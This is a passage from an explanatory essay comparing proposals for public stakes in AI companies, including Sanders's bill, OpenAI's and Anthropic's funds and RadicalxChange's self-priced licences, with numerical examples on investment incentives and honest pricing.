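|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company | Seven public commissioners | Americans, as Congress decides |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not stated | Not stated | Citizens, possibly through direct payments |
| Altman's share tax | 2.5% more each year | Not stated | Citizens |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic | Anthropic | Causes or groups that Anthropic chooses |

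### Giving shares to individuals

Some politicians and executives would rather give people their own shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Elon Musk has promised one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). People who own shares directly do not have to depend on a commission or on Congress approving a payment.

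RadicalxChange opposes this because of what happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government privatised state companies by distributing shares to every citizen. By its account, well-placed buyers bought the shares cheaply within weeks, creating an oligarchy instead of broad ownership. A family that cannot pay this month's rent may sell a share for 30 even if it would bring in 100 over the years, while a buyer with plenty of cash can wait for the returns.

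RadicalxChange concludes that a collective body should hold the shares and that selling them should be hard. Russia's history only partly supports this. Some of the largest fortunes came from auctions in 1995, when the government let well-connected banks acquire big stakes in oil and metal companies for far less than they were worth. Public ownership did not protect those shares, because officials could part with them on bad terms. A ban on early sales would protect individuals from selling in desperation, and Trump Accounts already generally lock up the money until a child turns 18. Neither such a ban nor an unsellable share in a fund would help an adult who needs rent money now.

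### What happens to investment

Critics of Sanders's bill say it would slow AI development. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects government directors to create perverse incentives and deprive customers of new products. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalisation.

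A truly one-time tax would do little to discourage future investment if investors believed it would never be repeated. But the bill also taxes new shares, which creates a large problem. Whenever a company issues a share to an investor or an employee, it must give the fund another one for free.

Imagine a company worth 200, half of which belongs to the fund and half to private owners. It wants to raise 20 from a new investor to build a data centre that will add V to its value. However many shares it sells, the private owners, old and new, will still hold exactly half of a company worth 200 + V. The new investor needs shares worth 20, so the old private owners are left with

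(200 + V)/2 − 20

They had 100 before, so they lose money unless V is at least 40. The company would therefore turn down a data centre that costs 20 and adds 35, despite the gain of 15. If the company paid for the data centre from its own profits, the fund would bear half the cost and the project would go ahead. But AI companies depend heavily on outside money. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026).

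Congress could fix this by exempting shares that a company sells at a fair price. If the company in the example sold shares worth 20 and kept the cash, the fund would own 45% of a company worth 220 instead of 50% of one worth 200, so its holding would still be worth 100. The public would lose some votes but no money, so the tax on new shares is necessary only if the aim is to keep half the votes.

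### Politicians with votes

Half the votes would let the commissioners block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders. The bill directs them to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Directors who represent the fund may pursue these goals even when this harms the company's finances. A government could abuse such power to reward friendly companies or influence what chatbots say about an election.

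The bill tries to prevent this. The president must choose commissioners from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House submit, no more than four of the seven may belong to one party, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They must publish their votes every quarter. But four commissioners are a majority, and when one party controls both chambers, its leaders also decide who is eligible for the other three seats. Requiring five votes for major decisions, or letting minority leaders draw up some of the lists, would make capture harder. A fund with non-voting shares would avoid most of the danger, but it would give the public money without any control.

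Sanders's office says of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". One clause could limit that ability, because it forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. The clause has a sensible purpose, since an owner of half of every AI company would profit if they all raised their prices. But if the commission wanted every company to delay a dangerous kind of model, its votes might be illegal, and if it restrained only one company, the others could go ahead.

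### A public with money at stake

Government ownership could also weaken outside regulation. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Tom's Hardware reports that news of the talks came days after Washington had delayed such a release. Prospect suggests that AI companies may want such a fund mainly to keep regulators at bay, "maybe even as a bribe". Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government owner would have a reason to keep the companies from ever failing. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

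RadicalxChange is more hopeful, arguing that people who own part of AI have a reason to shape it instead of merely resenting it. Governments also already have a stake in corporate profits through taxes, and they still regulate banks and drug companies. The danger probably grows with the size of the payment. Few people would overlook a serious risk for $6 a year, but many might resist a safety rule that threatened a family of four's $4,000. A broad fund like the one OpenAI describes would reduce this pressure, since a delay to one company's model would hardly affect the fund's value. Keeping the regulator's budget and staff entirely separate from the fund would also help.

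### Worldwide data and national dividends

Sanders's bill says that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but it pays only Americans. If everyone in the world shared the $350 billion equally, each person would receive about $43. RadicalxChange acknowledges this mismatch, which came up repeatedly in the discussion that led to its essay.

A national fund that pays only Americans excludes a Kenyan novelist whose book is in the training data and whose own government has no large AI company to tax. A defender of the fund can say that Congress has the power to tax American companies and a duty to Americans, and that most taxes work the same way. These points explain why a national fund is practical, but they don't justify excluding the novelist. Data equity would handle this case better, because contributors can own shares wherever they live.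 A national fund could also set aside part of its income for people in other countries, though a politician who proposed this would be offering voters a smaller dividend.

RadicalxChange sees more promise in countries that are building their own AI to avoid depending on the United States or China. If taxpayers finance a national model, they have the same claim as any other investor, and nobody has to take shares from existing owners. The training data will still come from many countries.

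### A licence with a self-declared price

The funds change who receives the profits, but each company still controls its models, apart from any influence the votes bring. RadicalxChange also wants to prevent owners from keeping important models that someone else could use better. It proposes partial common ownership, a rule under which holders set their own price for an asset, pay a recurring fee based on that price, and must sell at that price if asked. Setting a higher price protects the holder from losing the asset cheaply but also raises the fee.

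A simple model shows how the fee affects the price. A company holds a licence to run an AI model for a fixed term and values it at v. It names a price p and pays a fee of tp at the start, where t is the fee rate. The chance that a buyer takes the licence is q(p), which falls as the price rises. The company's expected payoff is

v + q(p)(p − v) − tp

The middle term is the profit from a sale multiplied by the chance of making one. At the best price, a small increase makes no difference to the payoff, so

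q(p) + q′(p)(p − v) = t

where q′(p) is the rate at which the chance of a sale changes with the price. If the company names its true value, p − v is zero and the equation becomes t = q(v). The company therefore does best by being honest when the fee rate equals the chance that somebody else would buy at the true value.

Suppose v = 100 and the possible buyer is equally likely to value the licence at anything from 0 to 200. The chance of a sale is then 1 − p/200, and the best price is

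p = 150 − 100t

| Fee rate | Price named | Fee paid | Average gain lost from missed sales | Kept from an improvement worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 6.25 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 125 | 31.25 | 1.56 | 7.50 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 5 |

Without a fee, the company asks for 150 and refuses a buyer who values the licence at 130, even though the company itself values it less. With a fee of one half, the company asks for what the licence is worth to it, and any buyer who values the licence more can get it. With a fee above one half, the company would ask for less than the licence is worth to it, and the licence could go to someone who values it less.

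The last column shows how much the fee reduces the reward for investment. If the company improves the model so that it is worth 10 more to any operator, the price the company names also rises by 10, and a fee of one half takes 5. A fee of one quarter takes half as much of that reward and still recovers three-quarters of the gains lost from missed sales. The best fee in practice would probably be lower than the one that leads the company to name exactly what the model is worth to it.

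The fee of one half is very high because, in the example, there is a 50% chance that a buyer who values the licence more will appear. If the chance in a given year were 5%, the yearly fee needed for honest pricing would be 5%.

### Taiwan's land and the threat to buy

From 1954 to 1977, landowners in Taiwan declared the value of their own land, and only the state could force them to sell at that price. RadicalxChange cites this as evidence that a single public buyer can keep owners' valuations honest as effectively as many bidders can, so long as it has enough money and follows clear rules. Limiting forced sales to a public buyer would matter for AI, since few people would want any bidder in the world to be able to force the sale of a powerful model.

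The condition about money is crucial. Suppose the yearly fee on land is 2%, but the state buys only 1% of plots declared at their true value each year. An owner whose land is worth 100 can save 0.8 a year by declaring 60. If this raises the chance of a purchase to 1.5%, the expected loss is 0.015 × 40, or 0.6, so the owner still gains by declaring too little. RadicalxChange does not report how often Taiwan bought land or how close declared values were to market prices. Its example shows that a government can run such a system for more than two decades, but not that owners declared true values.

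With AI, the public buyer might need tens of billions of dollars ready for a single purchase. It would also have to act fast, because a leading model can fall behind within months, whereas land keeps its value while officials decide.

### The best operator

A more basic difference is that AI models, unlike land, are also nonrival. Several companies can run copies of the same model at once, as long as they have enough computers, whereas two farmers cannot grow different crops on the same field. Transferring the field to the better farmer therefore creates a gain. But where there is no safety reason to limit the number of companies running a model, licensing all of them would do more good than making them compete for a single licence.

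RadicalxChange proposes to address the problem of control by separating ownership of a model from its operation. A public trust would own the model permanently. Approved operators would hold self-priced licences to develop and deploy it, and a more capable approved operator could take over a licence by paying the price its current holder had declared. This would require either a law transferring the model to the trust or government funding for the model from the start.

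The highest bidder for an AI system may still be the wrong operator, because it is the one who can earn the most, perhaps by keeping lonely users talking for hours or by spending less on safety tests. This is less of a problem with land, where the person who will pay most is usually the one who will use it most productively. RadicalxChange calls this difference one of the best arguments against applying partial common ownership to the most advanced AI. It replies that a democratic body could first decide which operators and uses are acceptable, then use price to choose only among those.

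This helps with uses that a rule can describe, such as a ban on selling the model for mass surveillance. It is less effective for care that an inspector cannot easily measure. If two operators pass the safety check, but one spends 20 more than the rules require on looking for hidden faults, that operator earns less from the licence, declares a lower price and is easier to displace. The public trust could pay for the extra work or count an operator's safety record as part of its bid, but officials would have to judge how much that care was worth.
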